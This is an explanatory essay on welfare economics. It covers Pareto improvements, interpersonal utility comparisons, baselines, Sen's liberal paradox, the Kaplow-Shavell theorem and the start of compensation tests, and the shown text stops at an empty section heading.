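# Pareto improvements, consent and compensation as ways to rank policies that leave some people worse off

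## Gains, losses and the problem of comparing them

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that ranks policies and other social arrangements by how well off they leave people. Moral philosophers have long worked on the same question. A policy here is any deliberate change to the arrangements people live under, such as a tax, a law or a building project. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others. One way to judge a policy is to add up the gains and the losses and compare the totals. This requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgments that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Since the 1930s, many economists have doubted that anyone can base such judgments on evidence. Three kinds of criteria are meant to avoid adding up gains and losses. The first is based on whether anybody loses, the second on whether the winners could compensate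 the losers or actually do, and the third on whether the people affected agree to the change.

### A road and three people

Suppose a town council is considering building a road. Ana would pay at most $100,000 to have it and Ben at most $30,000, on top of any tax they pay toward its construction. Cora lives beside the route and would accept the noise only if she were paid at least $60,000.

Ana's 100 and Ben's 30 are their willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain or prevent a change. Cora's 60 is her willingness to accept, the least a person would take to put up with a change or forgo one. The two amounts can differ even for the same person and the same change. The encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* illustrates this with oranges whose price falls from six cents to four. The most a buyer would pay for a licence to buy at four cents may differ from the least he would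 take to go without the lower price. Cora would need 60 to accept the road, but she could pay no more to stop it than she can raise, which might be 20.

Deciding who gains and who loses also requires a baseline, the situation to which a policy's outcome is compared. Here the baseline is that no road is built and everyone keeps their money. If the real alternative were a six-lane highway on the same land, Cora would count the road as a gain.

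A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A strict improvement makes every affected person better off. A mixed change makes some people better off and others worse off. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Evaluating outcomes*, "better off" means that the person prefers the new situation, which need not involve having more money.

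The road by itself is a mixed change. Now let Ana and Ben pay Cora 80, with Ana putting in 65 and Ben 15.

| | Road alone | Payment | Road with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +100 | −65 | +35 |
| Ben | +30 | −15 | +15 |
| Cora | −60 | +80 | +20 |

The road with a payment of 80 to Cora is a strict Pareto improvement. Any total above 60 would also work, as long as Ana pays less than 100 and Ben less than 30. At exactly 60, Cora would be indifferent, and the package would be a Pareto improvement but not a strict one.

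Both outcome columns add up to 70, although Cora loses 60 in one and gains 20 in the other. Unless a thousand dollars represents the same amount of good for all three people, that total doesn't prove that the road does more good than harm when nobody pays Cora.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists represent how a person values outcomes by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility. If the utilities are ordinal, only their order matters. Suppose Cora likes no road best, a road with a noise barrier second and a plain road least. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because the sizes of the gaps carry no information.

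With cardinal utility, the gaps between the numbers measure preference strength, or how much a person prefers one outcome to another. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng asks his reader to rank three situations: life as it is, life as it is plus a bite from a harmless ant, and falling into a pool of boiling water. The order is obvious, but so is the fact that the step from the bite to the boiling water is enormously larger than the step from no bite to the bite. An ordinal scale cannot express that difference, because one can stretch it in any way that preserves the order. One can change a cardinal scale only by multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

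Even cardinal utility does not permit adding across people. Suppose each person has a cardinal scale, and the road moves Ana up by 4, Ben up by 1 and Cora down by 3. The sum is +2. But a cardinal scale has no natural unit, so doubling all of Cora's numbers describes her just as well. The road then moves her down by 6, and the sum is −1. Adding the three numbers requires a further assumption beyond cardinality, that a unit means the same thing for each person.

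Nineteenth-century utilitarians, who judged policies by total happiness, made both assumptions. They treated utility rather like weight, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* puts it. Most twentieth-century economists gave up both assumptions, mainly because nobody had found an accepted way to measure utility. They kept ordinal utility and used money as the quantity they could compare between people. The same entry warns that ordinal utility and money do not fit together well, and the 70 in the road example illustrates why on a small scale.

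### Robbins's objection

The British economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known attack on interpersonal comparison in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He criticized an argument for redistribution that most English economists of the day accepted. They reasoned that the more of anything a person has, the less they value one more unit of it, and that this is true of income too. A pound therefore matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving it from the first to the second raises total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer.

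Robbins objected to the step from one person's satisfaction to a comparison between two people's. The claim that a person values each extra pound less is about the order in which that person would put various uses of money, and it doesn't show how their satisfaction compares with anyone else's. To support this, he contrasted two disputes. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind.

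Robbins knew that people compare different people's satisfactions every day. The assumptions behind these comparisons vary by time and place, and he took this as a sign that they are conventions. For tax purposes, Western democracies agree to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation said that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, Robbins wrote, one could call the view hateful but could not show it to be false.

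Robbins allowed such comparisons, though readers have often thought he banned them. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a comment he published in 1938, in which he describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and says political calculations that do not treat people as equals are, in most cases, morally revolting. He wanted economists to state their assumption explicitly, by saying that the transfer raises social welfare if people have equal capacity for satisfaction. The assumption comes from outside economics, and he thought its justification was "more ethical than scientific".

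*The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks 1939) compares testing how well an economy satisfies the wants of many separate people to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles and whose readings have no necessary correlation. An investigator could replace the thermometers with his own, judging society by his personal values, but Hicks left that to prophets and social reformers. The investigator could instead combine the readings, but this requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another, including the set that counts everyone equally.

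Even without comparing one person's gains with another's losses, we can look for changes that leave no one worse off. Hicks argued that such changes are improvements from any point of view. He also thought this approach applied to more changes than it seems to, once combined with an idea he took from Nicholas Kaldor. Under what economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay.

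### The case for comparing

A. C. Pigou was the leading figure of the tradition that Robbins and Hicks were criticising. His late reply, *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), separates the question of whether satisfactions can be greater or smaller at all from the question of whether anyone can find out which is greater. The thermometer image conflates the two. If every thermometer in the world broke, some days would still be hotter than others. In the same way, Pigou held, it is meaningful to say that A is happier than B even if nobody can check.

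He largely conceded that no one can check comparisons between people. One person's choice between two satisfactions provides a test, because they presumably pick the one they expect to be greater. No such test exists for satisfactions felt by different people. A parent's choice to give a treat to one son instead of another doesn't provide one, because the parent has to guess who would enjoy it more, and that is the comparison in dispute.

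Pigou argued by analogy that different groups of people probably get similar satisfaction, on average, from the same quantity of goods. Random groups turn out much alike on average in the features that objective tests can measure, so it is reasonable to infer that they are probably also alike in the features that tests cannot measure, including satisfaction. This is not a proof, but nobody can prove that other people have minds either, and everybody is sure that they do. Pigou put the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference.

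Pigou's presumption is a fair answer to the visitor with the caste theory. Nobody can refute the visitor by direct measurement, but there is very little reason to believe in a tenfold difference in capacity when no difference in bodies or behaviour supports it. The presumption is a weaker answer in the case of the road, because Pigou applied it to representative members of large groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds, and expressly not to any two individuals. It would have some force if ten thousand people were in Ana's position and ten thousand in Cora's, but it settles little between one Ana and one Cora, who may be unusually fond of driving or unusually sensitive to noise.

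Others have appealed to everyday judgments of how others feel. Irving Fisher, an American economist whose contribution to the volume *Economic essays* Robbins singled out for criticism, pointed out that people can tell from a dog's tail and bark when it is hungry or pleased, and can read one another far better than that. Robbins answered that Fisher had merely made a conventional assumption and proceeded from it. Ng uses extreme cases, arguing that most people would agree that your preference for an ant bite over boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's own preference for no bite over an ant bite. Anyone who denies that any comparison between people is possible must deny this one too, which is hard to do seriously. Ng grants that close cases are difficult in practice, but says that this is far from making comparison impossible in principle.

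Following the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, Ng also proposes the smallest improvement a person can notice as a common unit for comparing people's gains and losses. People cannot perceive very small differences. For example, someone who likes two spoons of sugar in coffee cannot taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. Ng's main premise is that social welfare rises if half the population is noticeably better off and the other half notices no loss. If half the people instead gain a step just too small to notice and the other half lose such a step, welfare should stay the same, provided that it varies smoothly with individual utilities. So if, among four people, the first and second move up one such step and the third and fourth move down one, welfare does not change. Nor does it change if the first and third then move up one step and the second and fourth move down one.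 After both changes, the second and third people are back where they began, the first is two steps up and the fourth is two steps down. A two-step gain for one person therefore offsets a two-step loss for any other, and social welfare is the sum of everyone's steps.

Robbins would have objected to the derivation's premise, which counts one person's barely noticeable step as equal to anybody else's. No experiment could show that the steps are equal. The premise also gives more weight in the total to someone with finer senses, who can tell more steps apart over the same range. Ng's construction makes comparison orderly by relying on an ethical assumption, as Robbins had expected. The two sides are closer than their reputations suggest, since both are willing to compare people's gains and losses, but they disagree about how much of the comparison is evidence.

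### Choice, desire and satisfaction

The difficulty of comparing gains and losses comes partly from conflating what a person chooses, how strongly they want it, and how much good it does them.

A person's choices show which option she prefers, but not by how much. If Ana votes for the road, her vote looks the same whether the road is worth 100 to her or 1. Her willingness to pay also shows how much else she would give up for it. Pigou accepted money as a measure of satisfaction, but only for small parts of a person's total. Someone with an income of £1,000 who spends £2 on a little more of one good probably expects about twice the satisfaction that £1 spent on another would bring. But nobody supposes that the whole £1,000 brings only a thousand times the satisfaction of the last pound. A hundred thousand dollars is a large part of most people's means, so a figure of that size is a rough guide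 even for Ana alone.

Between people it is rougher still. Suppose Ana earns 500 a year and Ben 50, again in thousands. Her 100 is a fifth of a year's income and his 30 is more than half of one. Ben may well want the road more than Ana does, although his figure is less than a third of hers. (To say so is to make an interpersonal comparison, and the dollar figures alone cannot confirm it or rule it out.)

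Strength of desire is not the same as benefit. Some economists had used the word "utility" for both, and Pigou objected that satisfaction is not always proportional to the desire that preceded it. People want things in the hope of a satisfaction that never arrives. Desire can even grow while welfare falls. A man on a fixed ration who becomes hungrier values his food more, and suffers more from the food he lacks. To illustrate the effect of habit, Pigou imagined two students of similar temperament who make the same tour of continental Europe, one in luxury hotels and the other in youth hostels, each used to his own way of living. He saw no reason to think that the rich one has the better time, though either might prefer more money at any given moment. Pigou also distinguished satisfaction from goodness, since many people think some satisfactions are better in kind than others, whatever their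 intensity.

These distinctions affect even the case that looked safest, the road with the payment. All three people prefer it to no road, so it is a strict improvement by CORE Econ's definition. Suppose Cora takes her 80 and then finds that the lorries wake her at four every morning, which she had not foreseen and does not get used to. She did prefer the deal when she signed, but if "better off" means more satisfied, she has lost and the deal is a mixed change.

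## The Pareto criterion and what it leaves unranked

Most writers on the Pareto criterion judge whether a person is better off by that person's own preferences. Tuzet, in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, gives the example of Adam, who prefers aguardiente, a strong liquor, to spring water, and Saul, who does not care which of the two he gets. Giving Adam the liquor and Saul the water is then better than the reverse, even if the liquor harms Adam's health. By the same standard, Cora's deal was an improvement for her because she preferred it when she signed, whatever the lorries did later.

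### Improvement and optimality

Let x and y be two complete states of affairs, and let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility in x. The utilities can be ordinal.

- Weak Pareto principle: if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every person i, then x is better than y.
- Strong Pareto principle: if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person i, and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one, then x is better than y.

The weak principle covers only strict improvements. The strong principle covers every Pareto improvement, including those that leave some people where they were, so anyone who accepts it must also accept the weak principle. An egalitarian might accept only the weak principle, approving any change that everyone prefers but objecting to one that gives the richest person in town another million and everyone else nothing. Economists often add Pareto indifference, the rule that x and y are equally good if every person is indifferent between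 them.

Both principles compare two states. Chapman points out in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law* that Pareto optimality is instead an attribute of one state. A state is Pareto optimal if no available change from it would be a Pareto improvement.

Suppose two people who always want more bread have ten loaves, eat four each and let two go stale. Moving from (4, 4) to (4, 5) is a Pareto improvement, but (4, 5) is not optimal, because one loaf still goes to waste. The division (10, 0) is optimal, since any loaf for the second person would have to come from the first. But moving from (4, 4) to (10, 0) is not a Pareto improvement, because the second person loses four loaves. Every division that uses up all ten loaves is optimal, and the criterion cannot rank any of them against another. The word "optimal" is therefore misleading, since an optimal division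 may be terrible.

A Pareto improvement does guarantee that total welfare rises, even without agreement on how to compare people. In the road example, doubling the numbers on Cora's utility scale turned a total gain into a total loss. No such change of units can do this to a Pareto improvement, because nobody loses. Conversely, if even one person loses, some choice of units makes that loss outweigh everyone else's gains. A change is therefore a Pareto improvement exactly when it would raise the total under every set of positive weights on the people affected.

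A Pareto improvement can raise total welfare by much less than another change would. Chapman describes a cold, hungry woman who trades her warm jacket for food with someone who is neither cold nor hungry. Both prefer the trade, so it is a strict improvement if it affects nobody else. It raises total welfare because she wanted the food even more than the jacket, though the jacket has probably gone to someone who needed it less. Total welfare might rise much more if the other person gave her the food and let her keep the jacket. But that would leave the other person worse off than the trade did, so the Pareto criterion cannot rank it against the trade.

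### How rarely nobody loses

Suppose a policy affects n people, and each is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others. The chance that nobody loses is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for the three people in the road example, 1 in 1,024 for ten people, and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. The criterion also ranks the two options if everyone loses, since keeping things as they are is then better. That doubles the chance that it can rank them, to about one in half a million for twenty people.

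Unlike separate coin tosses, people's gains and losses are often linked, and a vaccine or a better sewer helps nearly everybody. If the twenty people always gained or lost together, the chance that nobody loses would be one half, however many people there were. But even a policy that is very likely to help each person usually fails the test in a large population. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99 percent chance of gaining, the chance that all of them gain is about 1 in 23,000, and a national tax reform affects millions.

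A loss to even one person, whether large or tiny, prevents the Pareto criterion from ranking a policy above its alternative. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, compares two legal rules for a community of 100 people. Rule 1 makes each person better off by one unit of welfare. Rule 2 makes ninety-nine people better off by 1.1 units and one person worse off by 8. The totals are 100 and 100.9, so a utilitarian chooses Rule 2, even though everyone would have agreed to Rule 1. The Pareto criterion ranks Rule 1 above having no rule. It does not rank Rule 2 against having no rule, because one person loses 8, or against Rule 1, because ninety-nine people prefer Rule 2 and one prefers Rule 1.

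"Unranked" does not mean "equally good". If Rule 2 were just as good as having no rule, and also just as good as Rule 1, then Rule 1 would be just as good as having no rule. But everyone prefers Rule 1 to having no rule. The criterion gives no ranking in these cases, and a council that takes this as a reason to leave things alone has added a principle of its own.

### The choice of baseline

Because the criterion compares two states, whether a policy counts as a Pareto improvement depends on what it is compared with. Chapman imagines a factory that pollutes a stream that people downstream use for water. Cleaning up would cost the factory more than bottled water would cost the users, who would be quite content with it. Suppose the cleaning costs 50 and the bottled water 30, and the factory pollutes but pays the users 40.

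| | Users have a right to clean water | Factory has a right to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Factory spends 50 on cleaning | Users spend 30 on bottled water |
| Factory's gain or loss | +10 | −40 |
| Users' gain or loss | +10 | +40 |

The arrangement, in which the factory pollutes the stream and pays the users, is a strict improvement if the users have a right to clean water, but a mixed change if the factory has a right to pollute. The legal right fixes the baseline, and the Pareto criterion gives no guidance on who should have that right.

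Whether a policy leaves someone worse off can depend on forecasts as much as on rights. Suppose a pension fund pays 1,000 a month but is heading for insolvency, after which it would pay 600. A reform that cuts pensions to 900 leaves pensioners worse off than they are today but better off than they would be without it. Supporters and opponents of the reform can agree on these figures and still disagree on whether pensioners lose, if one side compares the reform with today's pensions and the other with pensions after insolvency.

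### Losing a bargaining chip

A harder problem arises when the baseline includes things that people could do but have not yet done. In another example, Adam owns a rare baseball card that means nothing to him. His friend Beth collects cards and would pay up to $100 for it. Adam likes Beth, and her having the card would be worth $5 to him. If he gives it to her, both gain, so the gift looks like a strict improvement.

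| | Adam | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Adam keeps the card and never sells it | 0 | 0 |
| Adam gives the card to Beth | +5 | +100 |
| Adam sells the card to Beth for $90 | +95 | +10 |

Compared with keeping the card in a drawer forever, the gift is a strict improvement. Compared with selling it for $90, it costs Adam 90. While he owns the card, he can still make that sale, and giving the card away ends the possibility. How much he loses depends on how likely the sale was. Keeping the card is worth 95 times the chance of a sale to him, so he does better to keep it whenever that chance is above 5 in 95, or about 5 percent. (This judges Adam by his prospects, and Pareto judgments under risk bring difficulties of their own.)

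Beth's good luck can hurt Adam even if nobody touches his card. If she finds another copy in her attic, she no longer wants his, and the card he could have sold for $90 is now worth nothing to him. He likes her and is glad for her, but may still be worse off on balance.

The same thing can happen with a veto. An online comment about Liverpool Street station in London gives an example, though its facts may not match the station's real history. The operator wanted to reopen Platform 3 on an Underground line but was refused permission because the platform lacked access for disabled passengers. The platforms already in use on that line lacked it too, so reopening Platform 3 would seem to help people who can manage the stairs without making those who can't any worse off.

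But suppose that making the platform accessible would cost £1 million. Disabled passengers and their supporters can offer to drop their objection if the operator spends the money, but only while the platform stays closed. The refusal may also influence other projects, because builders who have seen what happened at Platform 3 have a reason to include a lift from the start. If the platform opens anyway, they have a reason to exaggerate the cost of access, because an operator that admits to £1 million may have to pay it, while one that claims £10 million may get an exemption.

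Some people reply that the lost bargaining power is usually small compared with the direct gain, so a small payment to the person who loses it would make the change a true Pareto improvement. This is plausible when there are many buyers and sellers. If a hundred collectors want Adam's card, an extra copy in one attic hardly lowers its price. But a small payment would not make up for the gift itself, because Adam still gives up a card he could have sold at the full market price. When Beth is the only buyer, his loss grows with her gain, because the more she wants the card, the more he could have charged her.

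Anyone who calls something a Pareto improvement must name the options being compared. Adam's gift of the card to Beth is a strict improvement on no transfer, but compared with a sale it leaves Beth better off and Adam worse off. These statements do not conflict, because they compare the gift with different alternatives. Calling the gift an improvement on "the present situation" is ambiguous, since that can mean Adam keeping the card or Adam keeping it with a good chance of selling it. If the baseline is a sale at a particular price, such as $10, every other price makes either Adam or Beth worse off, so no change of price is a Pareto improvement.

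The loss remains after the options are named, but the argument is now about how likely the better bargain was. That is still unsettled for Platform 3. If a refusal were followed by years in which the platform stayed closed, with no lift and no negotiation, that would suggest the bargaining chip was worth little to anybody.

### Whether society is always at an optimum

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), Calabresi treats the lost bargaining chip as one example of a much more general difficulty. He uses "worse off" in the broadest possible sense. A person can be worse off because a change offends their morals, because they envy the people it helps, or because failing to object means giving up a claim to part of the gains. If all of these count as losses, he argues, people would already have made any change that hurt nobody, since nobody would have had a reason to object.

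On the usual view, high transaction costs, meaning the costs of making deals, keep society from reaching a better state that is available. In Chapman's stream example, the factory would have to identify every user downstream, bargain with each one and write an enforceable contract. Calabresi's definition also includes not knowing that a better arrangement exists and failing to agree on how to divide the gains.

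Calabresi rejects this view. The economist Ronald Coase had insisted that transaction costs are real costs, and Calabresi concludes that they limit what is possible just as technology does. Nobody calls an existing engine inefficient because a frictionless one would waste less fuel. A society in which transaction costs keep the factory and the users from reaching an agreement is in the same position. Given its knowledge and its ways of organising people, it is already at a Pareto optimum, or will get there at once. Any change must therefore either make somebody worse off or depend on an innovation, such as a better engine or a way of reaching agreement with lower transaction costs.

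He gives the same answer to people who want the government to step in where markets fail. If everyone knew of a regulation that would hurt no one, they would have adopted it already. If they have not, somebody expects, rightly or wrongly, to lose from it, and the winners cannot feasibly compensate that person.

Part of this argument is sound and useful. In the road example, the three people together gain $70,000. If surveyors and lawyers would cost $90,000, no payment to Cora can leave all three better off, so it is wrong to criticise the town for passing up a Pareto improvement. People make this mistake when they compare existing arrangements with an imaginary world where negotiation costs nothing.

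Whether a state is Pareto optimal depends partly on what one counts as a constraint. Calabresi treats a change as unavailable if people don't know about it. By that standard, a man who gets soaked because he forgot his umbrella was at his optimum, given his forgetfulness. If every reason people have not made a change also makes it unavailable, the present state is the only available one, and it is optimal by definition. The same is true of every past society, so the conclusion provides no information about any of them.

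Despite his title, Calabresi also accepts that a forced change may turn out, in retrospect, to have left everyone better off, and that it may be worth paying economists to convince people that a change would benefit them all. But those economists must be able to tell which changes would leave nobody worse off, which is what the Pareto criterion is for. It compares two states whether or not anyone can yet get from one to the other. So although Calabresi shows that the criterion is a poor basis for accusing a society of waste, it can still help people decide which innovations to look for.

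Geistfeld defends the criterion on another ground. He argues that unanimous agreement is just evidence of increased welfare to someone who cares only about welfare, but that for those who value people's freedom to run their own lives, the criterion also expresses a norm that anyone whom a change would otherwise harm should receive full compensation. That norm can still guide accident law, even though a driver cannot get every pedestrian's consent beforehand.

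Under Calabresi's broad definition of loss, the Pareto criterion can also keep whichever law already exists in place, a point Tuzet develops. Suppose some people want to drink and others are appalled that anyone does. Banning drinking would make the drinkers worse off, and legalising it would make those who disapprove worse off. Each side can therefore veto the change that would hurt it, and both the ban and its absence are Pareto optimal.

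### Sen's liberal paradox

One answer is that drinking is the drinker's own business, even if other people disapprove. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this answer can conflict with even the weak Pareto principle. The liberal idea is modest. In one of his examples, you should be free to decide whether to sleep on your back or your belly, whatever the majority prefers.

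Sen's best-known example involves a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of a book, which is *Lady Chatterley's Lover* in Econlib's retelling. The three possible outcomes are that nobody reads it, Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

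| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Under Sen's liberal condition, at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes for which their own preference settles the social ranking. Here each man decides whether he himself reads the book or nobody does.

1. Prude prefers nobody reading to reading it himself. That choice is his, so "nobody reads" is socially better than "Prude reads".
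2. Lewd prefers reading it himself to nobody reading. That choice is his, so "Lewd reads" is socially better than "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the weak Pareto principle, "Prude reads" is socially better than "Lewd reads".

The ranking now goes in a circle. Whichever outcome society picks, another one ranks above it, so no outcome is best.

The result also holds when the two men's choices have no outcome in common. Suppose one person's preference settles the ranking of a and b, and a second person's settles that of c and d. Let the first rank the four outcomes d, a, b, c from best to worst, and the second b, c, d, a. Then a is socially better than b because the first person prefers it, and c is better than d because the second person does. Both prefer b to c and d to a. So a is better than b, b than c, c than d, and d than a, which is again a circle.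 The same circle arises in a larger society if everyone else shares the two preferences on which these two agree. If both people had the final say over the same pair, the social ranking would be contradictory whenever they disagreed.

Sen's theorem thus shows that three conditions cannot all hold: the weak Pareto principle, the liberal condition, and the requirement that the ranking method work for any preferences people might have. The proof is sound, so critics have questioned the conditions. Hillinger and Lapham denied that the liberal condition captures what liberals believe. In his reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen pointed out that they did not dispute the theorem itself.

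In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Chang (2000) resolves the example by letting people waive their rights. If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, but both would rather have Prude read it. So Prude agrees to read it and Lewd agrees not to, which gives them the outcome they both prefer without anyone overriding either man's right. On Chang's account, the right not to read protects Prude from other people's wishes and includes the freedom to bargain it away.

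The bargain is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather put it on a shelf than read it. Somebody would have to make sure that he reads it, and supervising what a man reads at home is the kind of interference that liberals want to prevent. The waiver works well for a sale of land but rather badly for private life, where the liberal condition is most attractive.

Another option is to stop requiring the method to handle every set of preferences, on the grounds that prudes and lewds with such tastes are rare. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this escape is not easy for the republican account of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which faces a version of the same paradox. Mapping Ignorance reports that Hun Chung later generalised the result. He proved that the conflict can arise even if the theory allows each person to describe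 the same events differently, a change some had hoped might soften it.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Sen saw his result as a problem for the Pareto principle. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell reached a broader result in 2001 and used it to argue against methods that conflict with the principle. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2004) restates and defends that result. A method of assessing policies is welfarist if it depends only on people's utilities. Given a continuity assumption, a method that gives weight to anything else, such as whether punishments fit the crime, must sometimes rank one state above another that everyone prefers.

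If a method takes account of something besides utilities, there must be two states, x and y, that it rates differently even though each person has the same utility in both. Suppose it rates x higher. Let z be the same as y, except that each person has a little more of some good that everyone wants more of, such as money. Everyone is better off in z than in y, and therefore than in x. Continuity means that a tiny change in the amount of this good can change the method's rating only slightly. So if the extra amount is small enough, the method still rates z below x, although everyone prefers z.

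Suppose three people each have a utility of 10, and a judge rates states by adding up utilities, plus 5 if punishments fit the crime. A state with fitting punishments scores 35, and one without them scores 30. If everyone in the second state becomes better off by one unit, its score rises to 33. The judge still prefers the first state, even though all three people prefer the second.

The three people's utilities already include whatever they care about. If unjust sentences disgusted them, their utilities would be lower in the second state, and they might well not prefer it. The theorem applies to fairness that matters apart from what anyone affected wants. Someone who believes that criminals deserve their punishment, whatever people prefer, thinks fairness matters in this way, and may accept that respecting it will sometimes make everyone slightly worse off. But that person cannot both rate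 policies in this continuous way and accept the Pareto principle without exception.

Chang shows that the argument fails without its assumption of continuity. Suppose a judge considers fairness only to break ties in utility. If everyone's utility is the same in x and y, and x is fairer, she ranks x above y. But if y is changed to make everyone even slightly better off, she ranks y above x. She never rejects an option that everyone prefers, yet fairness still plays a small role in her decisions.

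Chang also has a method that gives fairness a much larger role. It starts from the fairest feasible option, to which everyone has a waivable right. If everyone prefers another option, that other option ranks higher. Otherwise, fairness takes priority. Kaplow and Shavell object that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this can happen only if everyone agrees to it. Such agreement is extremely rare in a large society, as the figures for n people suggest, and Chang expects the method to lead in practice to almost the same choices as fairness alone.

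However, the method violates independence, the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available. If Lewd can read the book, he can offer not to read it in exchange for Prude reading it. Prude agrees, so "Prude reads" ranks above "nobody reads". If the book is in a language that Lewd does not know and cannot learn, he has nothing to offer, and the ranking reverses.

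Kaplow and Shavell call violations of independence absurd. They imagine a society in which Bill, the richest person, can veto a change that would save everyone else from starvation. Chang replies that only an absurd theory of fairness would give Bill such a right. His reply seems right about Bill. In the case of the book, it seems reasonable for Prude's willingness to make a deal to depend on whether Lewd has anything to offer.

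Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, make a different objection. They accept the theorem for one society with one fixed set of individual utility functions. But in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a social ranking, welfarism also requires the same method for every possible set of utility functions. Suppose the people of two islands have different tastes, and one island ranks policies by total utility while the other ranks them by the utility of its worst-off person, because the islands have different religious histories. Each island considers only utilities when it ranks its own policies, and neither ever rejects what all its people prefer, but religious history has determined which method each one uses. To rule this out, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, including independence.

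Kaplow and Shavell agree with this but call it irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they are attacking are about decisions within a society. Someone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime wants this to count when their own country sentences people, and would not be satisfied by a method that considered only utilities within each country, even if the method varied between countries. Kaplow and Shavell have the stronger argument on this point. The comment corrects the theorem's scope, while Chang's discontinuous methods give people who want fairness to count within their own country a real way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

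### Preferences about other people's lives

The deadlock over drinking and the quarrel over the book both arise because people have preferences about what others do. Prude and Lewd each care what the other reads, and the people who disapprove of drinking care whether others drink. Tuzet proposes to disregard such preferences when judging who gains and who loses, unless they are based on harm to the person who holds them. He takes the test from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits interference with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others.

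With this filter, a ban on drinking makes drinkers worse off and nobody better off, so repealing it is a Pareto improvement. The filter also resolves the paradox of the book. Prude's only remaining preference is not to read it, and Lewd's is to read it. "Lewd reads" is then better than "nobody reads", because Lewd gains and Prude loses nothing that counts. "Nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads", because Prude gains and Lewd loses nothing that counts. The ranking is no longer circular, and the best outcome is "Lewd reads", in which each man does as he likes with his own time. But the filter saves the Pareto principle by changing the preferences it applies to, and in their unfiltered preferences both men would still rather have Prude read the book than have Lewd read it.

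Calabresi anticipated this kind of move. He accepts that some losses may not deserve consideration, but people do not agree unanimously on which ones, so anyone who excludes them is making a moral judgment of their own. He sees nothing in economics that justifies excluding some preferences and not others. A planner who uses the filter is not necessarily wrong, but can no longer claim to be only reporting what everyone prefers.

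It is also hard to decide which objections count. Tuzet gives Adam a wife, Eve, who objects to his drinking because it damages their life together and uses up their money. Her complaint is about his conduct, but it counts because the conduct also harms her, whereas a stranger's disapproval does not count. A worried friend and a neighbour whose taxes help pay for Adam's hospital care fall somewhere in between. Mill's answer was that society can bear the minor and indirect harm from people's private conduct for the sake of freedom, which again means weighing one good against another.

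A filter that removed every preference about other people would also remove the kind ones. Adam's pleasure in Beth's having the card would no longer count, and neither would a parent's wish for a child to do well. A planner could keep benevolent preferences and discard hostile ones, but that would require another moral judgment. If hostile preferences count, one person who resents every gain by anyone else could block every Pareto improvement, whether a town council would make it or, as some have claimed, an AI would.

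In other cases the criterion can rule out waste but cannot choose who benefits. Tuzet imagines that Adam and Saul both need a transplant, there is only one organ, and each man's preference is about his own body. Compared with throwing the organ away, giving it to Adam saves Adam and leaves Saul no worse off, unless Saul had a claim to the organ or a chance of getting it. The same is true of giving it to Saul. Tuzet's conclusion that the criterion could justify only giving the organ to neither man is therefore too strong.

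## Tests based on compensation that could be paid

In 1938 the British economist Roy Harrod pointed out that economists would have to give up much of their advice if they could recommend only Pareto improvements. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's taxes on imported grain, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. *Welfare Economics* recounts Harrod's argument that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Robbins had said economists had no scientific grounds to assume this. Harrod wrote that if economists followed Robbins strictly, the economist as an adviser would be "completely stultified".

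Kaldor replied the next year in a short note. He wrote that an economist could never prove that nobody would suffer from repeal, and needed only to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. Whether anyone should actually pay them was, he argued, a political question on which economists had no special authority. Robbins never adopted this argument. HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes a defence of repeal he published in 1981, in which he appealed to wider markets and greater liberty of choice.

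### The tests of Kaldor and Hicks

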